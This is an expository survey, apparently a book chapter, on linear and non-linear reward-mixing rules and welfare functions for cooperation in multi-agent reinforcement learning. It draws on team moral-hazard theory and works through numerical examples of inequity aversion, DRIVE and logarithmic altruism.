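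No linear rule can do this, even with negative weights. The slopes of F_1 at the target are −3.2 and −0.8. A player with those slopes as fixed weights would find x_1 = 0.2 the worst choice available, but the squared term makes it the best. Non-linearity therefore enlarges the set of reachable outcomes here. The drawback is that, near the target, player 1's mixed loss falls when either player's actual loss rises.

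Some efficient outcomes still cannot be equilibria under any budget-balanced rule that depends only on the losses, even if the rule has kinks, jumps or negative slopes. One example is (0.2, 0.8), which favours player 1 and gives losses of 0.08 and 1.28. The losses become 0.13 and 1.13 if player 1 raises its contribution to 0.3, and also if player 2 instead lowers its contribution to 0.7. The rule therefore assigns the same mixed losses after either change. Because the total falls by 0.1 and the budget balances, at least one player's mixed loss must fall, and that player could have made its change alone. The same is true of every efficient outcome except the even split.

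The argument fails if the rule can destroy part of a loss, since the total after mixing then need not follow the original total. But linear rules that burn money in this way already reach every target in this game, so non-linearity adds nothing. The argument also fails if the rule depends on actions, because the rule can then assign the loss from a deviation to whoever deviated. Payments that depend on the state can also change which states an agent wants to reach.

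### Holmström's theorem

A well-known theorem in economics rests on the same difficulty, that a result does not reveal who caused it. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmström, 1982) studies agents who produce something together, each bearing a private cost of effort. Nobody can observe the others' effort, so payments can depend only on total output. Effort levels are efficient if they maximize output minus everyone's costs. The theorem states that if efficient production needs effort from everyone, no budget-balanced division of the output makes the efficient effort levels an equilibrium.

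*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) gives a full proof, covering rules with kinks and jumps, that no rule that always divides exactly the team's output can deter every agent from working less than the efficient amount. Suppose output falls below the efficient level by a small amount ε. Any one of the n agents could have caused this by working a little less. At the efficient point, an agent's cost of producing one more unit equals the value of that unit, so whichever agent worked less would have saved about ε in effort. To deter all of them, the rule must cut each agent's pay by about ε, or about nε in total. But there is only ε less to divide, so with more than one agent the payments cannot fall far enough. The proof assumes that output and costs change smoothly with effort.

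Suppose two agents choose efforts e_1 and e_2, output is e_1 + e_2, and each agent's effort costs it e_i²/2. The efficient effort is 1 each, which gives an output of 2, total costs of 1 and a surplus of 1. If each agent receives half the output, its marginal gain from effort is 1/2 and its marginal cost is e_i, so it chooses e_i = 1/2. Output is then 1, costs are 0.125 each, and the surplus is 0.75.

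A more elaborate division doesn't improve on equal shares. Constant shares of θ and 1 − θ lead to efforts of θ and 1 − θ, so total effort is always 1, and effort costs are lowest when the shares are equal. By Iwata's theorem, constant shares can produce the outcome of any other budget-balanced rule. The best possible surplus is therefore 0.75, unless the agents randomise their efforts.

If the rule can destroy output instead of sharing it, it can pay each agent 1 when output reaches 2 and nothing otherwise. When the other agent's effort is 1, an agent that works less saves at most 0.5 in effort and loses a payment of 1, and one that works more is paid no extra. Both choosing 1 is therefore an equilibrium, with a surplus of 1. The rule pays out everything the team produces at this equilibrium, so the penalty destroys output only when the total falls below 2.

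### Bad equilibria and gentler penalties

The threshold rule has other equilibria. If one agent does nothing, the other would need an effort of 2 to reach the threshold. That effort would lower its payoff by 2 and earn a reward of only 1, so it also does nothing and the surplus is 0. Uneven splits of effort can also be stable. With efforts of 0.6 and 1.4, the second agent's effort lowers its payoff by 0.98 and earns it a reward of 1.

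A rule with a kink instead of a jump removes all of these. Let x be the output, and pay each agent the smaller of x − 1 and x/2. Below an output of 2, each agent loses the full value of every missing unit, so it prefers an effort of 1 even if the other does nothing. The only equilibrium is now (1, 1), where each agent earns 1 and the whole output is paid out. If output falls 0.1 short of 2, the rule leaves 0.1 undistributed. The straight line x − 1 would have the same effect on effort, but above an output of 2 it would pay out more than the team had produced. The kinked rule also requires agents to pay money when output is below 1. In training, this is just a negative reward, but it would be hard for a company to include in an employment contract.

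The local-slope argument doesn't cover these differences because it matches one equilibrium at a time. Two rules with the same slopes at the intended outcome can differ everywhere else, including in how many other equilibria they have and how strongly they punish deviations.

Burning money raises another problem in a firm, where the owner may keep the penalties. Iwata cites the economists Mukesh Eswaran and Ashok Kotwal, who object that such an owner can profit by secretly paying one worker to shirk. This problem does not arise for simulated agents, because nobody collects the reward removed from their training signal.

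### Ways around the theorem without burning money

Legros and Matthews (1993) found that many partnerships are efficient despite budget balance, including most of those in which agents choose from a finite list of actions. In the example above, suppose the only possible efforts are 0 and 1. An agent that receives half of the output would save 0.5 by doing nothing but lose 0.5 in reward, so it has no reason to leave the efficient outcome. Legros and Matthews also found that partners in many smooth problems can come close to efficiency if one of them occasionally takes an inefficient action at random.

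Better information also helps. *Joint production in teams* (Battaglini, 2006) shows that when output has several measurable dimensions and each agent makes a one-dimensional choice, an efficient balanced rule generally exists if there are more than n/(n − 1) output dimensions. Two agents therefore need three dimensions, while larger teams need only two. Under one further weak condition, the efficient equilibrium is also the only one that survives coordinated deviations by groups of agents. *Efficiency in Partnerships with Joint Monitoring* (Miller, 1997) shows that in a team of three or more, it is enough for efficiency that one member observes one other member's action and reports on it. If the report is bad, the rule gives the observed agent's pay to the others, which punishes that agent without discarding any pay.

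*A New Solution for the Moral Hazard Problem in Team Production* proposes an even simpler way to use information about contributions. The team that contributes least pays the team that contributes most, in proportion to the difference. The transfers balance, and contributing efficiently is each team's best choice whatever the others do. In an experiment, contributions came close to the optimum when the payment rate was right. Because the payment is proportional to the difference, the gain comes from knowing which team contributed less.

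Another solution works only for risk-averse agents. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, analysed a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one randomly chosen agent when output is low. The budget stays balanced because the spared agent receives what the others lose, and the risk of being punished keeps everyone working. A standard reinforcement learner maximises expected return and is therefore risk-neutral, so this threat gives it no extra incentive.

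### Why sharing full rewards escapes the theorem

Uniform mixing is linear and budget-balanced, yet it makes the efficient outcome an equilibrium. Holmström's theorem does not rule this out because uniform mixing shares the agents' costs as well as their output.

Suppose that each agent's reward in the example is half of the output minus its own effort cost, and that each agent keeps a share k of its reward and gives the rest to the other. Whatever k is, an agent still receives half of any extra output but bears only a fraction k of its own cost, so it chooses an effort of 1/(2k). With k = 1 this is 1/2, as before. With k = 3/4 effort rises to 2/3 and the surplus to 0.89, and with k = 1/2 the agents reach the efficient effort of 1.

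Cleanup works the same way, because the apples an agent misses while cleaning already lower its reward. In a firm, by contrast, workers can't transfer part of their tiredness to a colleague. Simulated agents can also have costs that their rewards leave out. If a robot's reward ignores its battery use but its owner pays for the electricity, mixing rewards leaves that cost with the owner. Holmström's problem then returns if the owners choose how hard their robots work.

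### Weights that adjust to the outcome

Even where some linear rule would lead to the same equilibrium, whoever sets the shares may not know which one. In Iwata's theorem, each worker's constant share equals the worker's marginal cost divided by its marginal product at the intended outcome, so setting the shares requires knowing both numbers.

Non-linear rules can sometimes produce suitable weights without this knowledge. Suppose a designer wants an agent to help whichever of two others is worse off. The agent could learn to reduce ℓ_1² + ℓ_2², which has slopes of 2ℓ_1 and 2ℓ_2. If the losses are 1 and 3, the second counts three times as much as the first, and if the losses switch, so do the weights. A weighted sum with fixed weights of 1 and 3 gives the same relative incentives when the losses are 1 and 3, but the wrong ones when they are 3 and 1. This rule is not budget-balanced, but balanced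 rules can have slopes that vary in the same way.

Alternatively, agents can learn the rule during training, as in D3C. Gemp and colleagues' bound on the price of anarchy does not depend on linearity, so agents could in principle use it to tune the parameters of a curved rule instead of a matrix. However, the bound assumes smoothness, which excludes a threshold, and a rule with a kink would need smoothing first.

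### The case for staying linear

Economists' models often produce complicated optimal contracts, but contracts in practice are often linear. In *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) recounts an explanation he developed with Paul Milgrom in 1987. A salesperson who earns a bonus for reaching a monthly target has a reason to delay sales until the next month if, near the end of the month, they are far below the target or have already reached it. With a fixed commission, one more sale is worth the same at any time. Holmström and Milgrom modelled an agent that sees its progress and adjusts its effort in each period. Under their assumptions about the agent's attitude to risk, the best contract is linear in total sales.

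Reinforcement learners can often observe their progress during an episode too. If an agent's mixed reward stops rising once its return passes some level, and the agent reaches that level halfway through the episode, it has no incentive to increase its return further.

*Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) assumes that an employer knows only some of the actions a worker could take. Suppose the worker receives a quarter of the output and has a known option worth at least 10 to it after costs. Any other option it chooses must be worth at least as much, so its expected pay is at least 10, expected output is at least 40, and the employer expects to keep at least 30. A bonus for passing a threshold gives no such guarantee, since the worker might discover a gamble that takes little effort, passes often enough to be worthwhile, and produces nothing the rest of the time. Carroll proved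 that under very general conditions a linear contract gives the employer the best guarantee.

Dai and Toikka (2017), in *Robust Incentives for Teams*, extended this to groups. Their example of a fragile rule is a tournament in which the agent with the higher output wins a bonus. Suppose each agent discovers an effortless way to win at the other's expense, such as taking credit for the other's work, but nothing gets produced if both do it. In the only equilibrium, both agents do it. Among budget-balanced contracts, paying each agent a fixed share of the output's value guarantees the most surplus, but the guarantee can still be worthless if the team is not profitable enough.

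This argument is somewhat persuasive for learning agents, because designers rarely know in advance which strategies training will uncover. But Carroll's employer and Dai and Toikka's designer must commit to a contract without seeing what the agents can do, so the argument is weaker when designers can watch the agents in simulation and correct the rule before it matters. A linear rule also can't fix a poor measure of success. In Holmström's example, an agent has two activities that both raise measured output, but only one has any value. A stronger incentive makes the agent do more of both, so the best commission is lower than it would be if the measure were accurate.

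## Non-linear functions of the rewards at each step

Non-linear mixtures are easiest to try when they transform the rewards at each time step, because each agent can then learn from the result with a standard algorithm. Researchers have built these mixtures from fairness penalties, products, small neural networks and messages between neighbours.

### Inequity aversion

Hughes and colleagues took their fairness formula from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, who developed it to explain how people behave in laboratory games. Hughes and colleagues compare its penalty for being behind (α) to envy and its penalty for being ahead (β) to guilt.

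Suppose two agents earn 3 and 1, with an envy coefficient of 1 and a guilt coefficient of 0.25. The gap is 2, so agent 1 learns from 3 − 0.25·2 = 2.5 and agent 2 learns from 1 − 1·2 = −1. Both results are also weighted sums:

F_1 = 0.75·3 + 0.25·1 = 2.5

F_2 = 2·1 − 1·3 = −1

If the rewards were 1 and 3 instead, the agents would swap weights. The rule is non-linear only because of this switch. The agent with the lower reward puts a negative weight on the other's reward, which the local-slope argument in the previous section ruled out. In the original example, agent 2 gains as much from making agent 1 lose two apples as from eating one itself.

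Hughes and colleagues observed this effect in a small test game. Two agents sit in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other, and the poorer agent can press a button that removes whatever the richer one has not yet eaten. Pressing the button brought no reward, so selfish agents had no reason to press it, but envious agents did so anyway. In another version, guilty agents pressed a button that gave away their own remaining apples.

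In longer games, agents rarely receive rewards at the same moment. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare smoothed rewards, in which older rewards gradually fade:

e_j^t = γλ·e_j^(t−1) + r_j^t

u_i^t = r_i^t − (α/(N − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} max(e_j^t − e_i^t, 0) − (β/(N − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} max(e_i^t − e_j^t, 0)

Here u_i^t is the reward that agent i learns from at step t, γ is the discount factor, and λ sets how quickly old rewards fade. Without smoothing, two agents that took turns eating would receive a penalty at almost every step.

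Smoothing also applies the coefficients to the same reward at many steps. If e_j keeps 97.5% of its value from one step to the next, an apple worth 1 adds 1 + 0.975 + 0.975² + … = 40 to the sum of e_j over time. With β = 0.05, an agent that is ahead of everyone then incurs a total penalty of 2 for eating that apple. The same β can therefore have a weak or strong effect depending on λ.

Hughes and colleagues tried many values and got their best results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. They tested the two penalties separately, in groups of five agents. In Cleanup, envy did not help, but with guilt, two of the five agents cleaned large amounts of waste throughout and the collective return was high.

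In Harvest, where apples grow back only if other apples remain nearby, the results were nearly the reverse. Guilt helped slightly, and envy helped much more. A single envious agent was enough, because it fined the others for eating too fast. The group ate more apples but lost a large part of its reward to the fines.

The difference comes from the behavior each penalty encourages. In Cleanup, a guilty agent can reduce its penalty by cleaning, which produces apples for the others, whereas fining an agent doesn't make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, agents have to limit how much they eat, and a well-timed fine directly discourages overeating. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties, the benefits disappeared. They conclude that the penalties work as an early warning, since the group loses apples only long after a patch is stripped.

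Guilty agents are easy to exploit, and Hughes and colleagues got cooperation only with a whole group of them. Their simplified model explains why. Suppose each defector earns d in the short run and each cooperator earns less, c. A guilt coefficient of b, with no smoothing, reduces a defector's reward by b(d − c) times the fraction of the group that cooperates. Defecting stops being the better choice only when that fraction exceeds 1/b, so with b = 2, more than half the group must already be cooperating. This is more likely in Cleanup, where several agents learn to clean early in training, than in Harvest, where agents learn to eat first.

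### Products of rewards

In a weighted sum, a large reward for one agent can make up for nothing at all for another. Haeri, Ahmadzadeh and Jerath (2022), in *Reward-Sharing Relational Networks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use a product instead. Their agents form a network in which w_ij measures how much agent i cares about agent j's reward, and agent i learns from

F_i = r_1^(w_i1) · r_2^(w_i2) · … · r_n^(w_in)

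If two agents receive rewards of 4 and 1, and both weights are 1, the product is 4. One more unit of reward for the richer agent raises it to 5, but one more for the poorer agent raises it to 8. If either agent gets nothing, the product is zero.

Haeri and colleagues tested this with three agents and three landmarks. An agent earned a reward while close to any landmark, and agent 3 moved more slowly than the others. They set every weight to 0 or 1 and named the six networks after kinds of society.

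| Network | Rewards in each agent's product | Behaviour after 500,000 training episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Survivalist | Its own | Agents 1 and 2 reach landmarks, pushing agent 3 aside if necessary |
| Communitarian | Everyone's | Agent 2 pushes agent 3 to a landmark, then goes to another; all earn similar amounts |
| Authoritarian | Its own and agent 3's | Fast agents help agent 3 before reaching landmarks themselves |
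| Collapsed authoritarian | Agent 3's only | Fast agents help agent 3, then stay near it or wander off |
| Tribal | Its own and the next agent's, in a circle | All earn similar amounts |
| Collapsed tribal | The next agent's only, in a circle | Agent 2 helps agent 3 and stays close to it; agents 1 and 2 earn little |

The choice of network clearly affects behaviour, but the benefit of the product is harder to judge. Haeri and colleagues, and Haeri (2021) in a shorter paper on the same experiment, report that it performed much better than a weighted sum, but neither paper gives results for the sum. The product is also an extreme rule in this task, because an agent's reward is zero if it is more than 0.2 from the nearest landmark and between 0.67 and 1 if it is closer. In the communitarian network, no agent receives anything unless all three are at landmarks at the same time.

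The landmark task also involves little conflict of interest. Gao and Ventresca (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior*, made this criticism and tested relational networks in Harvest and Cleanup with 5 to 20 agents. They found that the kind of connection an agent cares about changes how often it fines others in Harvest and how much it cleans in Cleanup. But they added neighbours' rewards instead of multiplying them, so their experiments don't show how a product would perform in a social dilemma.

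One known difficulty is that the product needs positive rewards. Consider a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and the other player −3. If both players learn from the product of their rewards, mutual defection is worth (−2)·(−2) = 4 and mutual cooperation only 1. Adding a constant to every reward makes them positive, but the choice of constant then affects the players' incentives:

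| Constant added | Product if both cooperate | Product if one defects | Product if both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 6.25 | 1.75 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 81 | 70 | 64 |

If 3.5 is added to each reward, mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because a player who switches to cooperation alone lowers the product of the rewards from 2.25 to 1.75. If 10 is added, cooperating is always better. An equally weighted sum of the rewards favours cooperation in this game whatever constant is added.

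### A reward function found by evolution

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, let an evolutionary process choose the function. Agent i learns from its own reward plus the output of a small neural network,

u_i = v_1·max(0, W_1·f_i + b_1) + v_2·max(0, W_2·f_i + b_2)

where f_i contains one number for each of five agents, with agent i's own number first. W_1 and W_2 are lists of weights on these numbers. In one version, the inputs are smoothed recent rewards, which shrink by 2.5% per step. In the other, they are the agents' own estimates of their future returns. The network has only 14 parameters. With two agents, it could reproduce inequity aversion exactly, using one term for being behind and the other for being ahead. With five agents, it can only approximate it.

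A population of 50 agents played Cleanup or Harvest in groups of five. The agents learned by ordinary reinforcement learning, while the parameters of their reward networks changed more slowly. From time to time, copies of successful networks with small random changes replaced unsuccessful ones.

At first, each agent had its own reward network, and selection favoured agents with high individual returns. In randomly formed groups, this did not help in Cleanup, where the total return stayed at about 0, and it helped only moderately in Harvest. Selection tended to make the networks selfish, since an agent that helps others earn more gains no advantage over them.

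Wang and colleagues found two ways around this. The first was to group agents that had recently been about equally cooperative. In Cleanup, they ranked agents by how much each had cleaned in the last episode. Cooperative agents then mostly benefited one another, and total returns were high. The same grouping without reward networks achieved nothing.

The other solution did not need this ranking. The reward networks formed a separate population, and in each episode all five players used the same one. Selection favored policies with high individual returns and reward networks with high total returns for the group. With random groups, this did as well as grouping by cooperativeness and as well as the inequity aversion of Hughes and colleagues. The reward networks worked best with recent rewards as inputs. Estimates of future returns gave worse and less stable results, probably because they are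 unreliable until the agents have learned to make them.

The evolved weights suggest that Cleanup barely needs a non-linear rule. One of the two outer weights, v_1 and v_2, was close to zero and the inner weights were positive, so the network was close to a weighted sum in which an agent gains when others have recently earned rewards. In Harvest, v_1 and v_2 were both large and had opposite signs. Such a network can reward an agent for the others' success up to a point and penalise it beyond that, which Wang and colleagues suggest may have helped to prevent overeating. They did not compare their networks with a tuned weighted sum, so the benefit of the extra complexity in Harvest is uncertain.

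### DRIVE

Coefficients that suit one set of rewards may stop working when a sensor wears out or prices change. For such cases, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, propose DRIVE (Dynamic Reward Incentives for Variable Exchange). Agents exchange messages with their neighbours, who may be all the other agents or only those in view. At each time step:

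1. Agent i calculates its advantage, r_i + γV_i(next) − V_i(now), where V_i is its estimate of its future return. If this is zero or more, the step went at least as well as expected, and the agent sends its reward r_i to all neighbours as a request.
2. Each neighbour j replies with Δ_ij = r̄_j − r_i, where r̄_j is its own average reward so far in the current training epoch. The reply is negative if agent i's reward is higher than the neighbour's average.
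3. Agent i adds the lowest reply it has received to its reward and subtracts the lowest reply it has sent:

F_i = r_i + min_j Δ_ij − min_j Δ_ji

If an agent has received or sent no replies, the missing term counts as zero. The advantage check is meant to single out defectors, who tend to do better than the agents they exploit. The minimum makes the penalty depend on the neighbour with the lowest average. Altmann and colleagues prefer it to a mean because, in a large group, a mean would dilute the effect of one badly exploited agent.

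In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose that one player keeps defecting while the other cooperates. The defector gets 0 and sends this as a request. The cooperator's average is −3, so it replies −3 − 0 = −3. The defector then learns from 0 − 3 = −3 and the cooperator from −3 + 3 = 0. When both players do the same thing, their rewards match their averages and nothing changes. The players therefore learn from this game:

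| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | 0, −3 |
| **Defect** | −3, 0 | −2, −2 |

Cooperating now gives −1 against a cooperator, where defecting gives −3, and 0 against a defector, where defecting gives −2. Cooperating is better in both cases, so mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium.

This calculation assumes a long history of exploitation. If the players have always cooperated before, the cooperator's average is still about −1, and it replies −1 to the first defection. In that round the defector learns from a reward of −1, the same as if it had cooperated. The penalty grows only as repeated defections lower the cooperator's average.

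Suppose every reward r becomes cr + b, where c is positive. The constant b cancels in each difference, so every reply is multiplied by c, and the mixed reward becomes cF_i + b. Altmann and colleagues also rescale the returns in each epoch to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This removes c and b, so the agents learn exactly as they would have without the change.

The proof requires the same change for all agents. If only one agent's sensor wears out, the differences no longer show who is exploiting whom. The proof also excludes non-linear changes, such as cutting off all rewards above a limit. If c gets close to zero, all outcomes become nearly equal and the agents briefly have little to learn from.

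MATE (Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange) has no such protection, because its agents reward each other with tokens of a fixed size. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a token must be worth at least 1 to guarantee cooperation. Tokens are usually worth 1, so they are too small if all rewards double. In LIO, agents learn how much reward to give each other, up to a maximum that users set in advance.

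Altmann and colleagues trained agents 20 times on each of four games: the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two-player Coins, four-player Coins, and twelve-player Harvest. With constant rewards, agents using DRIVE and MATE cooperated most in both Coins games and in Harvest. DRIVE was slightly ahead in four-player Coins, and MATE in Harvest.

The researchers then changed the rewards during training in four ways: a steady increase up to fivefold, an exponential decay, jumps from 10 to 14 times the original size, and a fading oscillation. The first three had no significant effect on DRIVE, and the oscillation briefly reduced its cooperation when rewards were close to zero. MATE became much less cooperative in every case except Harvest with steadily increasing rewards, and sometimes did worse than agents with no incentive scheme. LIO was robust to all the changes in four-player Coins but not in the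 other games.

Inequity aversion never beat selfish learning in the coin games, but this was not a fair test. Altmann and colleagues used α = 5 and β = 0.05, which Hughes and colleagues had chosen for games with fines. With these values, and ignoring smoothing, a player that is behind in two-player Coins learns from 6r_i − 5r_j. Picking up its own coin is worth 6, but picking up the other player's coin, which reduces that player's reward by 2, is worth 6 + 10 = 16. The envy penalty therefore encourages a player that is behind to take the other player's coins, which the game is meant to discourage.

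Altmann and colleagues also report that changing the rewards affected inequity aversion in the coin games. This is surprising because inequity aversion's penalties also depend on reward differences. If all rewards change from r to cr + b, its mixed rewards change in the same way as DRIVE's. Its poor results are more likely due to the choice of coefficients than to the scale of the rewards.

Better coefficients would only partly solve the problem. In the prisoner's dilemma without smoothing, a guilt coefficient above one third makes cooperation the best response to cooperation. But mutual defection remains an equilibrium for any coefficients, because a player that cooperates while the other defects gets −3 minus an envy penalty, instead of the −2 it would get by defecting too. DRIVE removes that equilibrium by compensating the exploited player.

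In games where rewards are rare, DRIVE also moves reward between agents that have not exploited each other. For example, if two agents each eat one apple every ten steps, both average a reward of 0.1 per step. When one eats, it sends a request of 1 and receives a reply of −0.9, so it learns from a reward of 0.1 and the other agent gains 0.9. This may help in Harvest, where agents tend to eat too fast.

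This compensation could cause problems in Cleanup, where Altmann and colleagues did not test it. An idle agent and a cleaner both have an average reward of 0, so they would receive the same compensation when a neighbour eats an apple. If only agents in view counted as neighbours, a cleaner in the river might receive nothing for apples eaten in the orchard, while an idle agent among the trees received full compensation.

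DRIVE also depends on agents following the protocol honestly. A defector that sends no request receives no negative reply, so in the prisoner's dilemma it keeps its reward of 0 instead of learning from −3. Altmann and colleagues argue that silence brings no stable advantage because the agent gives up possible gains from the exchange. But in their own analysis of this case, the defector keeps its full reward, which is more than it would get by cooperating.

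False replies are another weakness, since a single very negative reply can determine an agent's penalty. Missing replies matter less in large groups, because a defector that sends its requests still faces a penalty if at least one exploited neighbour answers honestly. These problems matter if the agents have different owners, but not when one designer trains all the agents and calculates the mixed rewards centrally.

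### Reward without a source

With two agents, DRIVE is budget-balanced, because one agent gains whatever the other loses. With three or more, it can create reward. Suppose a defector earns 0 and its two neighbours earn −3 and −2 on average and at the current step. The neighbours reply with −3 and −2. The defector loses only the larger amount, 3, while the neighbours gain 3 and 2, so the total reward rises by 2, from −5 to −3. With several defectors and one victim, DRIVE can instead destroy reward.

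The other schemes don't preserve the total either. Inequity aversion only subtracts from it, the evolved networks can add or subtract, and a product of rewards can be very different from the total. Like Gemp and colleagues, Willis and colleagues object that the source of such rewards is often unexplained. They add that independent, self-interested agents may have no reason to adopt these rewards.

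Agents can also pursue an invented reward for its own sake. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, tested an earlier method called CNM, which gives agents a bonus for punishing behaviour that the group disapproves of. In the game Coins, both agents ended up punishing every action to collect the bonus and never learned to pick up coins.

Tang and colleagues' own method instead takes reward from agents when they punish others. Each agent learns to recognise actions that harm it, punishes worse actions more heavily, and punishes less often if punishment has not reduced defection. The method outperformed the others they tested, but they set the fine by hand for each game, from 0.4 in a hunting game to 2.1 in a snow-clearing game. They chose each value to cancel out what an agent could gain by defecting, so if the rewards doubled, the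 fines would have to double too.

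## Non-linear welfare functions of the agents' long-run returns

The schemes in the previous section compare the agents' rewards at each time step, but designers usually care more about each agent's total reward over the episode. A welfare function combines the agents' expected returns V_1, …, V_n into a single score, W(V_1, …, V_n), which all agents learn to increase.

### Four ways to score a group

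Four functions recur in this research:

- The sum is V_1 + … + V_n. Economists call it utilitarian welfare.
- The sum of logarithms is log V_1 + … + log V_n. The outcome that maximizes it also maximizes the product of the returns, or Nash welfare, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Engineers who divide capacity in communication networks call this goal proportional fairness.
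- The generalized Gini function sorts the returns from lowest to highest and adds them up with positive weights w_1 > w_2 > … > w_n that sum to 1. The lowest return gets the largest weight.
- The minimum, or egalitarian welfare, is the return of the worst-off agent.

Here is how they score two possible outcomes for a pair of agents:

| Welfare function | Returns of 9 and 1 | Returns of 4 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
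| Sum | 10 | 8 |
| Sum of logarithms | 2.20 | 2.77 |
| Generalized Gini, weights 0.7 and 0.3 | 3.4 | 4 |
| Minimum | 1 | 4 |

Only the sum is higher for the unequal outcome. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the Gini function would also be higher for that outcome, at 4.2 against 4. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that these functions have the same optimum when there is a single agent or when all agents have the same reward.

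Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, set three conditions for a fair welfare function. The score must rise if one agent gains and nobody loses, it must rise if reward moves from a richer agent to a poorer one so that the gap narrows, and it must not depend on which agent is which. The Gini function and the sum of logarithms meet all three conditions. The plain sum of returns does not change when reward is transferred, so returns of 9 and 1 score the same as 5 and 5. The minimum does not rise when only better-off agents gain, so 4 and 9 score the same as 4 and 4.

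*Fair Algorithms with Probing for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025) favours Nash welfare, the product of the agents' returns, partly because multiplying all returns by the same constant leaves the best outcome unchanged. The sum and the minimum share this property but, unlike them, Nash welfare keeps it when the constant differs between agents. Switching agent 1's rewards from dollars to cents while agent 2's stay in dollars multiplies every product by 100, so the ranking of outcomes stays the same, whereas the sum now counts agent 1's money 100 times as heavily as agent 2's.

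### Weights that move during learning

A learning agent improves its policy by following a gradient, the direction in which small changes to the policy raise the objective fastest. Let θ_i be the parameters of agent i's policy. By the chain rule,

∇_{θ_i} W(V_1, …, V_n) = Σ_j (∂W/∂V_j) · ∇_{θ_i} V_j

As in the local-slope argument for mixed losses, the slopes ∂W/∂V_j replace fixed weights. A non-linear welfare function therefore acts as linear mixing at each update, but with weights that change as the returns change.

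| Welfare function | Weight on agent j | Weights when the returns are 9 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Sum of logarithms | 1/V_j | 0.11 and 1 |
| Generalized Gini, weights 0.7 and 0.3 | The weight for agent j's rank | 0.3 and 0.7 |
| Minimum | 1 for the worst-off agent, 0 for the rest | 0 and 1 |

With a logarithmic welfare function, one more unit of reward for the poorer agent counts nine times as much as one for the richer agent. The weights are never negative, so agents have no reason to harm those ahead of them, unlike envious agents under inequity aversion. The scheme is not budget-balanced, because every agent in the group puts the same weight on agent j's reward and these weights need not add up to 1.

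Suppose that two robots share a charger for 10 hours. Robot 1 earns 4 for each hour of charging and robot 2 earns 1.

| Objective | Hours for each robot | Returns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10 and 0 | 40 and 0 | 40 |
| Sum of logarithms | 5 and 5 | 20 and 5 | 25 |
| Minimum | 2 and 8 | 8 and 8 | 16 |

At the logarithmic solution, moving one hour from robot 2 to robot 1 raises robot 1's return by 20% and lowers robot 2's by 20%. Because these changes balance, the solution is proportionally fair, meaning that the percentage changes from switching to any other feasible division add up to zero or less. The balance also gives the robots equal hours instead of equal returns. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) describes the same effect in a model of radio transmitters, where the logarithmic objective gives every transmitter equal power but not an equal outcome.

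Fixed weights cannot keep the returns at 20 and 5, even if the designer knows that these are the right returns. The weights at that point are 1/20 and 1/5, and with these weights an hour of charging adds 0.2 to the objective whichever robot gets it, so every division of the 10 hours has the same score. With any other ratio of weights, one robot gets all the hours. The logarithm keeps the robots at 5 hours each because its weights change with the returns. If robot 1 gets more than 5 hours, its weight falls and robot 2's rises.

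The Gini function doesn't respond gradually like this, because its weights change only when the agents switch ranks. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, it gives robot 1 all 10 hours, just as the sum does. If the larger weight is above 0.8, it equalises the returns at 8 each. No choice of weights makes it settle on a point in between. This fits a theorem by Siddique and colleagues, who study single policies that serve several users. They show that for the Gini function and other piecewise-linear functions, the fair policies are among those optimal for some weighted sum.

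### Altruism on a logarithmic scale

Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov Games*, combine logarithms with partial altruism. In a one-shot game with payoffs R_1, …, R_n, agent i maximizes

log R_i + a · Σ_{j≠i} log R_j

where a is the altruism level. At a = 0 the agent is selfish, and at a = 1 all agents maximize the same sum of logarithms.

Consider a two-player social dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays each player R. If one player defects alone, it gets T and the other gets S. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if neither player gains by defecting, which means that

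(1 + a) log R ≥ log T + a log S

If T is larger than R, this gives

a ≥ log(T/R) / log(R/S)

For T = 4, R = 3 and S = 1, the threshold is 0.26. If players added up payoffs instead of logarithms, the condition would be a ≥ (T − R)/(R − S) = 0.5. The logarithm lowers the threshold because it measures relative changes, and a lone defector raises its own payoff by a third but cuts the other player's by two thirds. Xu and colleagues also show that the threshold never exceeds 1 in a social dilemma with positive payoffs.

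Their theorem covers only whether cooperation is stable once both players cooperate, not whether they can escape mutual defection. Suppose that mutual defection gives each player P = 2. A player that switches to cooperation alone gets 1 while the other gets 4, so the switch is worthwhile only if log 1 + a log 4 is at least (1 + a) log 2. This requires a = 1, compared with 0.5 under linear altruism. The threshold is higher because the logarithm, which discourages exploiting others, also gives more weight to the loss from being exploited. For a between 0.26 and 1, the logarithmic game therefore has two equilibria, mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

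Both thresholds depend on where the payoff scale starts:

| Objective | Altruism at which cooperation becomes stable | Altruism at which mutual defection stops being stable |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithms of the payoffs | 0.26 | 1 |
| Logarithms after adding 10 to every payoff | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Payoffs without logarithms | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Adding 10 to every payoff leaves the players' possible gains and losses unchanged but makes the relative differences between payoffs smaller. The logarithm is then nearly linear over the range of payoffs, so the game behaves almost as it would under linear altruism. The choice of zero point therefore affects how strongly the function favours equality.

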